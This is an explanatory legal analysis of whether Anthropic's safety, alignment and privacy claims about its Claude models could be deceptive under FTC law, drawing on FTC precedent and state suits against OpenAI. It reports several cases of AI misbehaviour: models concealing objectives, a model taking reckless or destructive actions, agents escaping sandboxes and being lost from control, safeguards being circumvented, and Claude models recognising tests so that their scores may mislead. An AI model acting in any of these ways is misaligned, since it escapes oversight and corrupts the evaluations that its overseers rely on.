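Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that people inside the company share this concern. According to Nolan, risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. The risks include AI systems acting harmfully "at scale without human intervention", and Anthropic becoming worse at measuring its models' alignment as they learn to conceal their objectives. The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

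In the passage most relevant to customers, Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In June it had told customers that the safeguards on Fable were robust enough for general release. The two statements are compatible, and the launch post made a similar admission further down. They differ mostly in emphasis, since the launch post used the phrase "safe for general use" in its first sentence and the filing spent dozens of pages on what could go wrong.

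Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Nolan described its risk disclosures as perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz found the prospectus too mild, saying that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. They differ because Nolan compared Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compared the filing with Anthropic's earlier statements. Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its development alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. That conclusion fits Anthropic's removal of its binding promise to halt.

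Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors and called for a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so the gap is not a failing under securities law. But Anthropic wrote its longest list of warnings for people buying its shares, and few Claude users are likely to read it.

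### Sincere purpose or selling point

Some observers think Anthropic means what it says about safety. Molly White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, shared an essay whose writer argues that the company's safety justifications work because, to Anthropic, "they aren't justifications". The writer thinks Anthropic really believes that only it takes superintelligence seriously enough, and that this belief explains decisions outsiders find cynical or naive. Mowshowitz's complaint that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety also supports this view, because it implies that the company is willing to pay.

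Others see Anthropic's safety warnings as marketing. Asked about Mythos on a podcast in April, Altman said it was "clearly incredible marketing" to announce that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and has an obvious interest in this reading, but it has other support. Buyers who hear that a model is dangerously good at hacking also learn that it is capable, and media mentions of Mythos surged after Anthropic announced it with restricted access.

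Anthropic's conduct offers some support both for the view that its safety claims are sincere and for the view that they are marketing. It blocked almost every biology question on a new flagship model, which annoyed paying customers and is hard to explain as marketing. But it also dropped its promise to halt development, which suggests that it was not acting purely on principle, although it could believe that stopping alone would do no good. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day. Their statements suggest that fear of the technology is real inside the company, but Coxon was also accusing Anthropic of not acting on that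 fear.

Most likely, Anthropic's leaders believe AI is dangerous and have also learned that talking about the danger helps sell Claude. An FTC case would depend on particular statements, some of which are far easier to check than others, and would not have to settle the leaders' motives.

### The six kinds of claim compared

| Kind of claim | Example | Main audience | How checkable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
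| Self-description | "an AI safety and research company" (website, October 2026) | Everyone | Barely. The corporate structure is on record, but no test decides what counts as a safety company. |
| Comparison with other models | "more aligned behavior than models from other developers" (system card, June 2026) | Researchers and business buyers | Partly. A checker needs the tests, the list of models and the scores. |
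| Promise about process | Risk reports "every three to six months" (website, October 2026) | Policymakers and researchers | Easily for publication dates. Internal procedures require company records. |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" (launch post, June 2026) | Consumers and business buyers | Well, with the test records. Broader words such as "robust" are harder to check. |
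| Privacy promise | "We won't use this data to train new Claude models" (launch post, June 2026) | Business buyers | Well, but only with access to Anthropic's systems and logs. |
| Announcement of an achievement | About 950 agents found a CRISPR-like enzyme system in 21 hours (September 2026) | The public, scientists and business buyers | Partly. Outside biologists can study the enzymes, but only Anthropic's records show how much people guided the search. |

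## When a safety claim is deceptive

The FTC could more easily challenge Anthropic's specific statements about tests and data than its description of itself as a safety company. The test for deception comes from the Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a letter to a congressional committee that summarized earlier FTC and court decisions. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency still relies on the letter, and Mufarrige cited it in his March speech.

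### The three parts of the test

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said, left out or did something likely to mislead customers, that those customers would be interpreting it reasonably in their situation, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to show that any customer was actually misled.

A claim can be express or implied. "We won't use this data to train new Claude models" is express because its meaning is clear from the words themselves. An implied claim comes from the document as a whole, including how its parts are arranged. If a developer prints "independently tested" beside a photograph of a child doing homework, many parents would conclude that the tests covered use by children, even though the words mean only that an outsider ran some tests. The FTC can often establish an implied claim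 from the page alone, but in less obvious cases it needs outside evidence, such as a survey of readers.

An accurate statement can also mislead by leaving out facts. Larkmere's 99% figure was such a half-truth because it was true only of single-message tests. Not every omission is deceptive, though, even when the missing facts would have helped buyers. Mufarrige gave the example of a driver, who can do without the details of internal combustion but needs to know a car's full price. By the same reasoning, Anthropic does not have to copy a system card into a launch post, but it must include any facts needed to keep the post from misleading.

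Sellers are not liable for every foolish reading of their claims. The 1983 statement gives an example from an older case, in which a few people believe that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. But if a claim conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. This makes the word "safe" risky for sellers, because it could mean that a model is difficult to misuse, that it seldom acts against its user's wishes, or that it is suitable for a twelve-year-old.

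The FTC also considers a claim's audience. It would judge an advertisement offering a cure to terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, and a drug advertisement for doctors in light of what doctors know. A system card is closer to the advertisement for doctors because it has an expert audience, which Anthropic's home page does not.

The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. Without a presumption, it can show materiality with a reliable survey or evidence that customers pay more for the advertised feature. The safety presumption fits Anthropic's claims imperfectly because many of them concern harm to outsiders, such as a stranger using Claude to attack a hospital. A subscriber who wants help with a spreadsheet may not choose a chatbot on that basis. Alignment is more obviously a quality of the product.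 Anyone who lets Claude run commands on a work computer has good reason to care whether it takes "reckless or destructive actions", as the Mythos 5 system card says that model sometimes does.

The FTC does not have to prove intent, because a customer who pays for protection that does not exist loses the same money whether the seller lied or made a mistake. Larkmere's manager cut the qualification for reasons of style, but that would not be a defence. Proof of intent still helps the FTC, which presumes that a meaning the company intended is a reasonable interpretation and that a claim the company knew to be false is material.

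Under the 1983 statement, the FTC is also more cautious about suing over inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. Claude's users can tell within a day whether it writes good code, but not how well it resists misuse, so the risk of losing their business does little to deter false claims about its resistance.

### Puffery and safety slogans

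Puffery is praise too vague or subjective for a reasonable buyer to rely on as fact. The FTC generally doesn't challenge it, but context can make such praise deceptive. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that nobody takes such words literally. The FTC answered that the phrase, alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, made buyers more likely to believe the antenna was better than its competitors.

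Uber's advertising is a well-known example of safety claims challenged as deceptive. In December 2014 the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued the company under California consumer-protection law, partly over its promise of the "safest ride on the road" and its praise for its driver background checks. The checks did not use fingerprints, and the prosecutors argued that an applicant could therefore pass under someone else's name. Uber settled in April 2016, agreeing to stop using the slogan and to pay $10 million, plus another $15 million if it broke the terms.

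The settlement did not resolve whether the slogan was puffery. A federal judge in San Francisco had already considered that question in 2015, when he refused to dismiss a separate suit by taxi companies over Uber's "safest ride" claims. The judge thought a reasonable reader could take the claims to mean that an Uber ride was measurably safer than a taxi ride. Uber had surrounded the slogan with details about its screening, which made it sound like a conclusion based on evidence.

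In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for features that need an attentive driver. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay alert. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the names were misleading, but it delayed suspending Tesla's licences to give the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the department said that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid suspension. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding.

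Neither California case applied Section 5, so neither binds the FTC, but both show that a short phrase can count as a factual claim if customers could use it to decide how much to trust a product. The FTC has taken a similar view. According to Mufarrige, it alleged that the grocery delivery company Instacart had falsely promised a "100% satisfaction guarantee", among other things, and Instacart agreed in December 2025 to refund $60 million to customers it had wrongly charged for subscriptions.

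Anthropic's description of itself as "an AI safety and research company" is a much weaker basis for a deception case than Uber's slogan. It names a field of work, makes no comparison with other companies and is true in its ordinary sense, since Anthropic does research AI safety. The FTC could argue that readers also take it to mean that Claude is safer than other chatbots, but it would probably need a survey to prove that. The phrase would be more useful as background in a case about a more specific claim, just as "electronic miracle" affected how readers understood the other claims about the antenna.

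Anthropic's stated "commitment to" AI safety is an unusual claim because its truth depends on what the company's leaders think. The FTC can challenge a statement of opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold that opinion. An internal message could therefore matter a great deal, although evidence of sincere fear inside Anthropic makes such a case unpromising.

"Made safe for general use", the phrase Anthropic used to launch Fable, is closer to "Autopilot" because it describes a product and presents it as something the public can use. A business might have read it as a promise that Fable would not damage its files, not just that Fable was hard to misuse. That reading goes further than the post did, but it may not be unreasonable.

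### Comparisons with rivals

In its June system card, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 shows "more aligned behavior than models from other developers". An AI researcher would probably take this to mean that Mythos 5 scored better on Anthropic's tests than the rival models Anthropic tried. A general reader could take it to mean that Mythos 5 is more aligned than every rival in every setting. Because researchers are the main audience for system cards, the FTC would have difficulty holding Anthropic to the broader reading. If a salesperson pasted the sentence into a pitch to a hospital, the FTC could hold Anthropic to what the hospital would understand it to mean.

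In November, five months after the system card, Anthropic defined "safer" as better test scores. People who read the card in June could not have known this definition, but it does limit what later readers can reasonably assume, at least if they have seen it.

Even on the narrow reading, the comparison could mislead if Anthropic omitted a strong competitor, tested an outdated version of one, or relied on tests that resembled Claude's training. There is no public evidence that it did any of these things. A reader could check most of this from the list of models and the test settings.

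An unnamed partner said Fable had the most robust hacking safeguards it had tested, but Anthropic did not name any competitor's model in the comparison. If the partner had tested no competitors' models, the claim would be accurate but would still mislead buyers who assumed it had. The claim would not be misleading if the partner had tested the leading models from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic could have strengthened it by naming them.

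### Promises that a company later changes

A company that changes its policy has not necessarily deceived anyone. Whether it has depends on what customers reasonably believed when they relied on the promise and how the company acted while the promise was in force. The 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services among the practices the FTC has found deceptive, but it gives no rule for a promise about future conduct that a company openly withdraws.

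The FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, is a useful guide. The company promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers, and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected both to the broken promise and to applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway could have changed its terms for future customers if it had told them.

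Anthropic's promise to halt development, which it openly withdrew early in 2026, is harder to challenge. Three sets of facts would make a deception case plausible:

- Anthropic never intended to keep the promise when it made it.
- It passed the point at which the promise required a halt, and carried on while the promise was still in force.
- It went on presenting the promise as binding after withdrawing it.

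No public evidence establishes any of these. The FTC would also need to show that the promise affected purchases. The best witness would be a company that signed a long contract with Anthropic in 2025 because of the promise, but no such customer has come forward publicly.

Smaller process promises are easier to prove false but less likely to affect what customers buy. If Anthropic published a risk report after seven months, having said that it publishes them "every three to six months", the breach would be easy to show from the dates, but hardly any customer would have bought a different chatbot because of it.

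### Whether warnings cure a bolder headline

Accurate text lower down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline. The FTC judges an advertisement's overall impression and is sceptical of fine print. A false claim that draws a customer in may violate the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. A qualification works best when it clarifies an ambiguous headline, and badly when it contradicts the headline.

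In the Fable launch post, Anthropic put its warnings about jailbreaks and the limits of its hacking tests close to the claims they qualify. Someone who read the whole post would be unlikely to believe that Fable was impossible to misuse. The headline still matters for people who read no further, but "safe for general use" does not promise perfect safety, so the warnings explain the phrase more than they contradict it.

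A system card is a poorer place for a warning that ordinary customers need, because it is a separate, highly technical document that most subscribers have no reason to open. A warning there may be adequate for researchers, who do read system cards.

The restriction on AI development work that Anthropic disclosed only in Fable's system card is therefore a better basis for a case than any of the company's broad statements about safety. Because Anthropic had promised to announce any switch to a weaker model, customers could easily have concluded that they would always know when a safeguard had reduced the quality of an answer. The FTC may presume that performance is material because it is a central characteristic of the product. Anthropic could answer that the restriction mainly affected AI developers, who were the most likely to read the system card, and that it soon began notifying users.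 Both points would reduce the harm, but they don't explain why the launch post left the restriction out.

The October prospectus came too late to inform customers who bought Fable in June, and it was written for investors. It could even help the FTC, because Anthropic warns in it that its safeguards "have been" circumvented, which gives investigators a reason to ask when the company knew. If Anthropic knew of a serious weakness before launch and left it out of the launch post, the FTC could presume that the omission was material. If the circumventions happened after launch, the prospectus only confirms a risk that the launch post had disclosed.

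### Privacy promises and scientific announcements

Anthropic's privacy promises easily meet most of the legal test for deception because they are express, they concern definite actions, and business customers pressed for them. A single proven breach could make "We won't use this data to train new Claude models" false, whereas a single jailbreak would not disprove a claim that safeguards are robust.

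Materiality is the most likely point of dispute. In its 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, while Mufarrige thinks that privacy claims often matter less than claims about price or function. The two views are compatible if a company can rebut the presumption with evidence that customers ignored the promise. Anthropic would struggle to do this for its business customers, since it changed its product to satisfy them. There is less evidence that the promise mattered to consumers.

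Scientific announcements can mislead customers about what they would get. When Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had designed proteins with "no human assistance", it implied that a drug company could expect similar results without experts guiding the model. Crediting the agents with the CRISPR-like discovery would mislead buyers in the same way if scientists had chosen the databases, suggested the search and discarded the false leads.

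The FTC has already challenged claims about how an AI product was developed. In the Workado case, it objected to the accuracy figure and to the company's claim that it had developed its detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia. According to the complaint, Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing effectively. In a case against Air AI, the FTC has challenged the marketing of a "conversational AI" that the company said could replace human customer service staff. Both companies were selling the product directly. Anthropic's discovery was also science news and is less directly connected to any sale.

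The FTC can regulate only commercial speech, a limit that the FTC (2016) restated in a policy on advertising. The agency would therefore have to show that the announcement promoted Claude to buyers before considering whether it misled them. A launch post that lists prices clearly promotes the product to buyers.

### Business customers as consumers

Businesses can count as consumers under Section 5. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered to a Senate committee in April, includes small businesses among the consumers the agency protects from deception. Air AI's alleged victims were small businesses. Mufarrige also cited a 2026 appeals court decision against Corpay, which sells fuel cards to companies that run vehicles. The court found that Corpay had violated Section 5 by falsely telling customers they would pay no transaction fees and by failing to make clear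 that a discount was not guaranteed.

Anthropic therefore could not escape the law by showing that only companies had read a claim, but it could argue that those companies understood the claim better than the public would. A bank's security team knows that "single-turn" means one message at a time, and it may run its own tests before signing. A five-person accounting firm is more like an ordinary consumer. Anthropic sells to both, often through the same web page, and the FTC could judge that page by how the less expert reader would understand it.

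Large customers also have contracts, lawyers and the means to sue, so protecting them is a less obvious priority for a consumer-protection agency. This would affect the FTC's choice of cases more than its chances of winning them.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may consider an AI developer's safety claims before the FTC decides anything about Anthropic. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states use the same lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common. The states mainly allege that OpenAI's products were harmful and that the company called them safe without good grounds.

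The states allege that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers, gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and presented the product as "trustworthy and reliable". Bernard and Hendrix report that, in their complaints, the states treat OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status and its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research as parts of a façade. The states also say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

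Each suit relies on the state's own consumer fraud law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Montana adds claims under its privacy law, and Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The consumer fraud laws resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, and some states, including Arizona and Idaho, direct their courts to consider how the Act has been interpreted. A ruling that a particular safety statement was puffery could therefore influence arguments about Anthropic, but it would not bind the FTC.

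*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The company also asked for industry-wide policies. On rogue agents, it told reporters that a continuing review had found nothing close to the Hugging Face attack. Fortune noted that all the states' allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, has since found that some of that version's protections do not work as intended.

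Other states have brought similar cases. Florida sued in June under its deceptive and unfair trade practices law. Texas followed on 23 October and wants to hold Altman personally liable, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). The Texas complaint prominently quotes Altman's old remark that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world". Amodei's estimates of the danger would be just as easy to quote. Such a warning can show that an executive knew of a risk, but it also makes it harder to argue that the company hid it.

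California's suit in November is the closest parallel for Anthropic, because it concerns claims about how a developer tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored experimental models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has also admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California calls the assurances misleading to both customers and the public. The FTC would also have to show that such assurances affected consumers' choices about a product.

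The table compares the statements at issue in these cases with the nearest ones by Anthropic.

| Alleged OpenAI statement | Nearest Anthropic statement | Strength of the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers | None as prominent; Anthropic's main claims concern hacking, weapons and alignment | Weak |
| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | Anthropic is working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems | Moderate. Anthropic's version describes an aim. |
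| OpenAI is a nonprofit with a public mission | Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust | Weak while the structure works as described |
| More computing power will go to safety research | Anthropic will halt development if it cannot control its models | Moderate. Anthropic openly withdrew its promise. |
| Experimental models run in secure sandboxes under close monitoring | The protections promised in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Potentially strong, depending on what Anthropic's records show |

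The parallel is weakest on harm. The eight states describe suicides, violence and bad medical advice among users of a chatbot that they say has nearly half the American market. This makes it easy to argue that safety claims mattered to families. A case about Anthropic's claims would more likely involve programmers, companies and technical terms, and its victims would be harder to identify.

Anthropic is a defendant in a California suit that rests on a different legal theory. On about 12 November, four advocacy groups sued it, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings about catastrophe, accepts them as correct, and argues that the companies are endangering the public. It even calls the companies "frank" about the danger. Plaintiffs in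 a deception case would have to argue nearly the reverse, that customers came away thinking the products were safer than they are.

### The policy statement on AI

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to issue a policy statement on how Section 5's ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. The order was concerned mainly with state laws. It asked the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require developers to alter a model's truthful outputs. The theory is that a developer who makes a model give a less accurate answer to comply with a state law may be deceiving the model's users.

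The deadline was 11 March 2026. Mufarrige discussed AI and deception at length the next day without mentioning a policy statement, which suggests that the FTC had not issued one on time. It is unclear whether the FTC has issued one since. A statement confined to the order's subject would have little bearing on Anthropic's advertising, because it would cover models' outputs to users, not companies' claims about their models. It also could not change the wording of Section 5, so the 1983 test would still apply to a launch post.

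## What evidence a safety claim needs

A company can break the law by making a true safety claim if it lacked good evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, when it made the claim. Anthropic should be able to substantiate its statements about particular tests from its own records. Broad claims that a model is "safe" or "robust" are harder to substantiate, because no existing test shows how a frontier model (one of the most capable available) will behave everywhere people use it.

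### The reasonable-basis rule

The rule goes back to a 1972 FTC decision about a Pfizer treatment for minor burns and sunburn. A law review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, reports the agency's warning that a claim without a reasonable basis would violate Section 5 whether or not the product worked as advertised. The FTC explained in a 1984 policy statement that a seller who makes an objective claim also implies that it has grounds for the claim. Buyers would trust the claim less if they knew the seller had no grounds for it, so such a seller has misled them about something that matters.

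The FTC can therefore challenge a claim in two ways. It can prove that the claim is false, which for an AI safeguard might take months of expert testing. Or it can show, mainly from the company's own files, that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim.

When an advertisement gives no hint of how much evidence lies behind it, the FTC weighs six considerations, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors. For a claim that a model's safeguards stop hacking requests, they might work as follows:

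- The type of claim. An assurance about safety calls for more evidence than a remark about convenience.
- The product. A subscriber who uses a model for ordinary work learns nothing about its safeguards, and so depends on the seller's word.
- The consequences of a false claim. A successful attack could shut down a hospital, though most of the victims would be outsiders and not the customers who read the claim.
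- The benefits of a true claim. Buyers who know which safeguards work can reward the developers that build them. This counts against demanding so much proof that developers say nothing.
- The cost of getting the evidence. A large developer can run a thousand test requests cheaply. It may have no way to measure, before release, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.
- The amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. Researchers have no agreed standard for AI safeguards.

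On balance, the considerations favour a demanding standard of evidence for a safety claim, because customers cannot check the claim and a mistake could be serious. But the FTC would have to find experts to say what the standard is, and Anthropic could find others who disagree.

Evidence that a company gathers after making a claim has limited use. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, when judging whether gaps in the earlier evidence mattered, and when drafting an order. If later tests prove the claim true, the agency considers a complaint "often inappropriate", but the company has still broken the law. Anthropic had retrained Fable's biology classifier by August, so tests of the new version could not substantiate what the company said about the old one in June. When the evidence was gathered matters only if the FTC alleges a lack of substantiation, because it can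 use evidence from any time to allege that a claim was false.

The 1984 statement also describes how the FTC planned to request substantiation, and the 2026 investigation does not fit that plan well. The agency had found that "rounds" of publicised, near-identical demands to whole industries were expensive and achieved little. It decided to rely on nonpublic requests to individual companies, and expected to reveal such investigations only rarely before they ended. In 2026 it publicly confirmed an industry-wide investigation within hours of the first news report. The policy allows the FTC to investigate several companies at once, so this breaks no rule, but it is a small sign that the agency wants more from Anthropic than support for its advertisements.

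### When an advertisement says that tests prove something

A seller that cites tests takes on a heavier burden. The leading modern case concerns POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010, when the FTC filed its complaint, the company and its owners had spent more than $35 million on medical research and sponsored over a hundred studies. The dispute was over how they used that research.

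Judge Srinivasan's opinion in *POM Wonderful, LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015) describes how POM advertised favorable results and omitted unfavorable ones. In one small study, ten patients drank the juice for a year and nine did not, and a measure of plaque in the arteries fell by up to 30% among the drinkers. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference, but POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning either trial. POM also promoted a study of erectile dysfunction using the result from an unvalidated one-question measure, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). It left out the result from the same study's validated questionnaire, which was far from significant (p = 0.72).

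The court distinguished efficacy claims from establishment claims. In an efficacy claim, the seller says that a product works, and needs a reasonable basis for saying so under the Pfizer factors. In an establishment claim, the seller says or suggests that science has shown that the product works. If the seller names a particular kind of support, it must have exactly that support. If it says only that the benefit is "proven", it must have enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the relevant field.

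The FTC had concluded from expert testimony that scientists would want at least one randomised controlled trial to support a claim that a food treats or prevents disease. POM objected that such trials cost too much. The court replied that a company without one could still make a health claim if it disclosed the limits of its research. POM's advertisements might have done so by stating that the evidence was inconclusive, but adjectives such as "promising" and "preliminary" were not enough, because the advertisements otherwise described the results in wholly positive terms.

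The FTC lost on one point, its order that POM have two trials behind any future disease claim. The court struck this down as a blanket rule because it could keep true and useful information from consumers, but accepted one trial as a general requirement.

An AI developer has more opportunity than POM did to select favourable results, because it can run dozens of tests on each model in a few weeks. An investigator would need the full list of tests, including those not reported in a system card.

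The case also matters to the executives whose testimony the FTC has demanded. Matthew Tupper, POM's former president, argued that he was not personally liable because one of the owners had the final say over advertisements. The court disagreed because Tupper had edited advertising copy and had authority to decide which advertisements ran. The FTC did not have to show that he knew the advertisements were misleading, because it was asking only for an order about future conduct, not money. Nothing public suggests that the agency is considering a case against any individual at Anthropic.

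### Four cases about AI products

The FTC has applied these rules to at least four companies that advertised the accuracy, safety or skill of their AI products. All four settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Evolv neither admitted nor denied them, and neither did Workado, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

| Company and product | Claim | Missing or contrary evidence, as alleged | Main terms of the order | FTC chair at final approval |
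|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items and cuts labour costs by 70% | Missed a seven-inch knife; a more sensitive setting brought 50% false alarms | No claims about detection, false alarms or testing without evidence; some schools may cancel contracts | Lina Khan (December 2024) |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Zero gender or racial bias; among the most accurate on the market; trained on millions of faces | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth; outside the top 100 on one federal measure; about 100,000 people's faces | No claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to fake images without testing | Khan (January 2025) |
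| DoNotPay, "robot lawyer" | An adequate substitute for a human lawyer | No tests of whether it performed at a lawyer's level | $193,000, notices to subscribers, and no such claims without evidence | Khan (January 2025) |
| Workado, AI-text detector | 98.3% accuracy | 53.2% accuracy on non-academic text | No claims about effectiveness without evidence, which it must keep; notices to customers | Andrew Ferguson (August 2025) |

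Only the Workado order dates from the FTC's present leadership. Ferguson became chairman on 20 January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported the final IntelliVision order on 14 January, the day the FTC announced it. The FTC approved the DoNotPay order on 16 January, also before he took over, but did not announce it until 11 February, when MLex published *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims* (2025).

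The four cases are a fair guide to what the present FTC would expect. The change of chairman matters less for them than it did for Rytr, whose order the agency later set aside. The commissioners voted 5-0 in each of the three earlier cases, so Ferguson, then a commissioner, supported all of them. Mufarrige has since said that tackling deception is critical if people are to adopt a new technology widely, and gave Workado as an example.

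#### Evolv

Evolv's scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states, according to the FTC. In October 2022, one of them reportedly missed a knife that was then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false positive rate reached as high as 50%, according to Ferguson. A seller that claims its scanner detects weapons and ignores harmless items therefore needs evidence for both at the same setting, since a scanner can catch more knives by also flagging more laptops. NBC Chicago found this problem in Rockford, Illinois, where a district spent over $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. They detected five knives but repeatedly flagged harmless items such as laptops.

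Reducing an AI classifier's interruptions can also weaken its protection. To substantiate its August claims about the retrained biology classifier, Anthropic would need to show that the same version interrupts less often and maintains protection.

The FTC also objected to Evolv calling its outside tester, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, "fully independent". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), which supported the complaint in full, summarised the allegation that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from its report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. Anthropic did not call the unnamed partner that praised Fable's hacking safeguards "fully independent", but the FTC could still ask who chose the tests, who paid for them and whether Anthropic changed the results before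 publication, though no public evidence suggests that it did.

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) defines the evidence Evolv now needs. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated it objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. It must also hold up against the whole body of relevant evidence, so Evolv can't just quote one good study, as POM did. The order gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot for at least 30 days before buying, probably because the pilot had let them judge the scanner for themselves. A large company that tried Claude for months before signing could similarly judge its reliability, but hardly its resistance to expert hackers.

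#### IntelliVision

IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The company also claimed that nobody could fool its system with a photo or video, but it lacked tests good enough to support so absolute a claim.

The claim of "zero gender or racial bias" is more relevant to Anthropic because people disagree about what bias means. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) leaves the definition of bias open. Ferguson reasoned that because IntelliVision could have said what it meant but did not, it must substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One such interpretation was equal error rates for all groups, which the software did not have.

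"Safe" and "aligned" are at least as ambiguous as "bias", so under Ferguson's reasoning Anthropic would have to either define such words where customers read them or have evidence for each thing they might reasonably mean. His concurring statement is not binding, and it concerned a claim of "zero" bias, which leaves no room for exceptions, but it does set out the current chairman's reasoning.

#### DoNotPay and Workado

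The FTC treated DoNotPay's comparison of its chatbot to a human lawyer as unsubstantiated because the company had not tested whether the chatbot performed like a lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its work. By the same logic, a company that claims its AI matches skilled people needs to have compared the two. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 had matched or beaten experts at designing proteins would require records of how the experts did on the same task.

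A company that makes a claim must have evidence for it, even if someone else built the underlying technology. Workado claimed that its detector's accuracy held "across all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025), but the detector suited only academic writing. The FTC noted in its complaint that Workado had not built or trained the underlying model, which anyone could download, but this did not excuse the company. Similarly, a start-up that builds a product on Claude and advertises it as safe could not simply point to Anthropic's system card, which does not cover the start-up's product.

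### What tests of a frontier model can show

Anthropic has three main kinds of public evidence for its safety claims. Its system cards give test results from around the time of release. In its risk reports, the company combines such results with facts about how it uses and protects its models to argue how likely serious harm is. Outside evaluators run their own tests or review the company's reasoning. A scanner company that tested its product as thoroughly as Anthropic tests Claude would have a good answer to most of the charges against Evolv.

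Unlike scanners, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project, and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate doesn't show whether the newer models are better behaved, which is what matters to a customer, or better at recognising tests.

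In 2016 the FTC sued Volkswagen over advertisements for "clean diesel" cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen designed the software to cheat, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic did anything similar, but deception does not require intent. If a developer knows that its model often recognises tests but quotes the scores without a warning, readers could reasonably take those scores as a measure of normal behaviour.

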